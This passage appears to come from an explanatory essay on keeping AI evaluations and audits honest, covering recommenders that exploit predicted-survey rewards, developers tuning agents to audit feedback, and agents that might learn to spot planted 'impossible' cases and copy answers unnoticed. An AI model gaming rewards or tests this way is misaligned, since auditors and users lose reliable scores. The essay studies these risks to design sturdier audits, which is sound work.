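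Human opinions are less secure as outside evidence. Milli and colleagues describe a discussion in which experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms now predict how users would answer survey questions about a post and use the prediction in ranking. The prediction is probably a better reward than clicks alone, but it is itself a kind of reward model, and a recommender can find posts for which the predicted answers are more favourable than the real ones. New surveys would catch this, unless the feed had also changed what people say they want.

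The more detail developers see from an audit, the more easily they can tailor agents to it. If they see every failed question, they can correct those answers and nothing else, and even an overall score lets them choose between agents, as in the example above. Wahi's system hides the held-out cases from the models that propose changes and uses the score on them only as a warning. In the one test large enough to be informative, performance rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. The similar gains are encouraging, but the gain on the held-out cases amounts to only two cases.

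Impossible cases lose their value in the same way if agents learn to recognise them. An agent could then copy the answers to all the other cases without triggering an investigation. Wahi hasn't seen this happen, but admits that it could.

The best protection is a supply of evidence that developers haven't used before. A yearly audit like the one Illinois requires could provide it, if auditors wrote new questions each time and kept them secret. If they reused questions, a company could score higher every year without cheating, just by keeping whichever agents had happened to score well.
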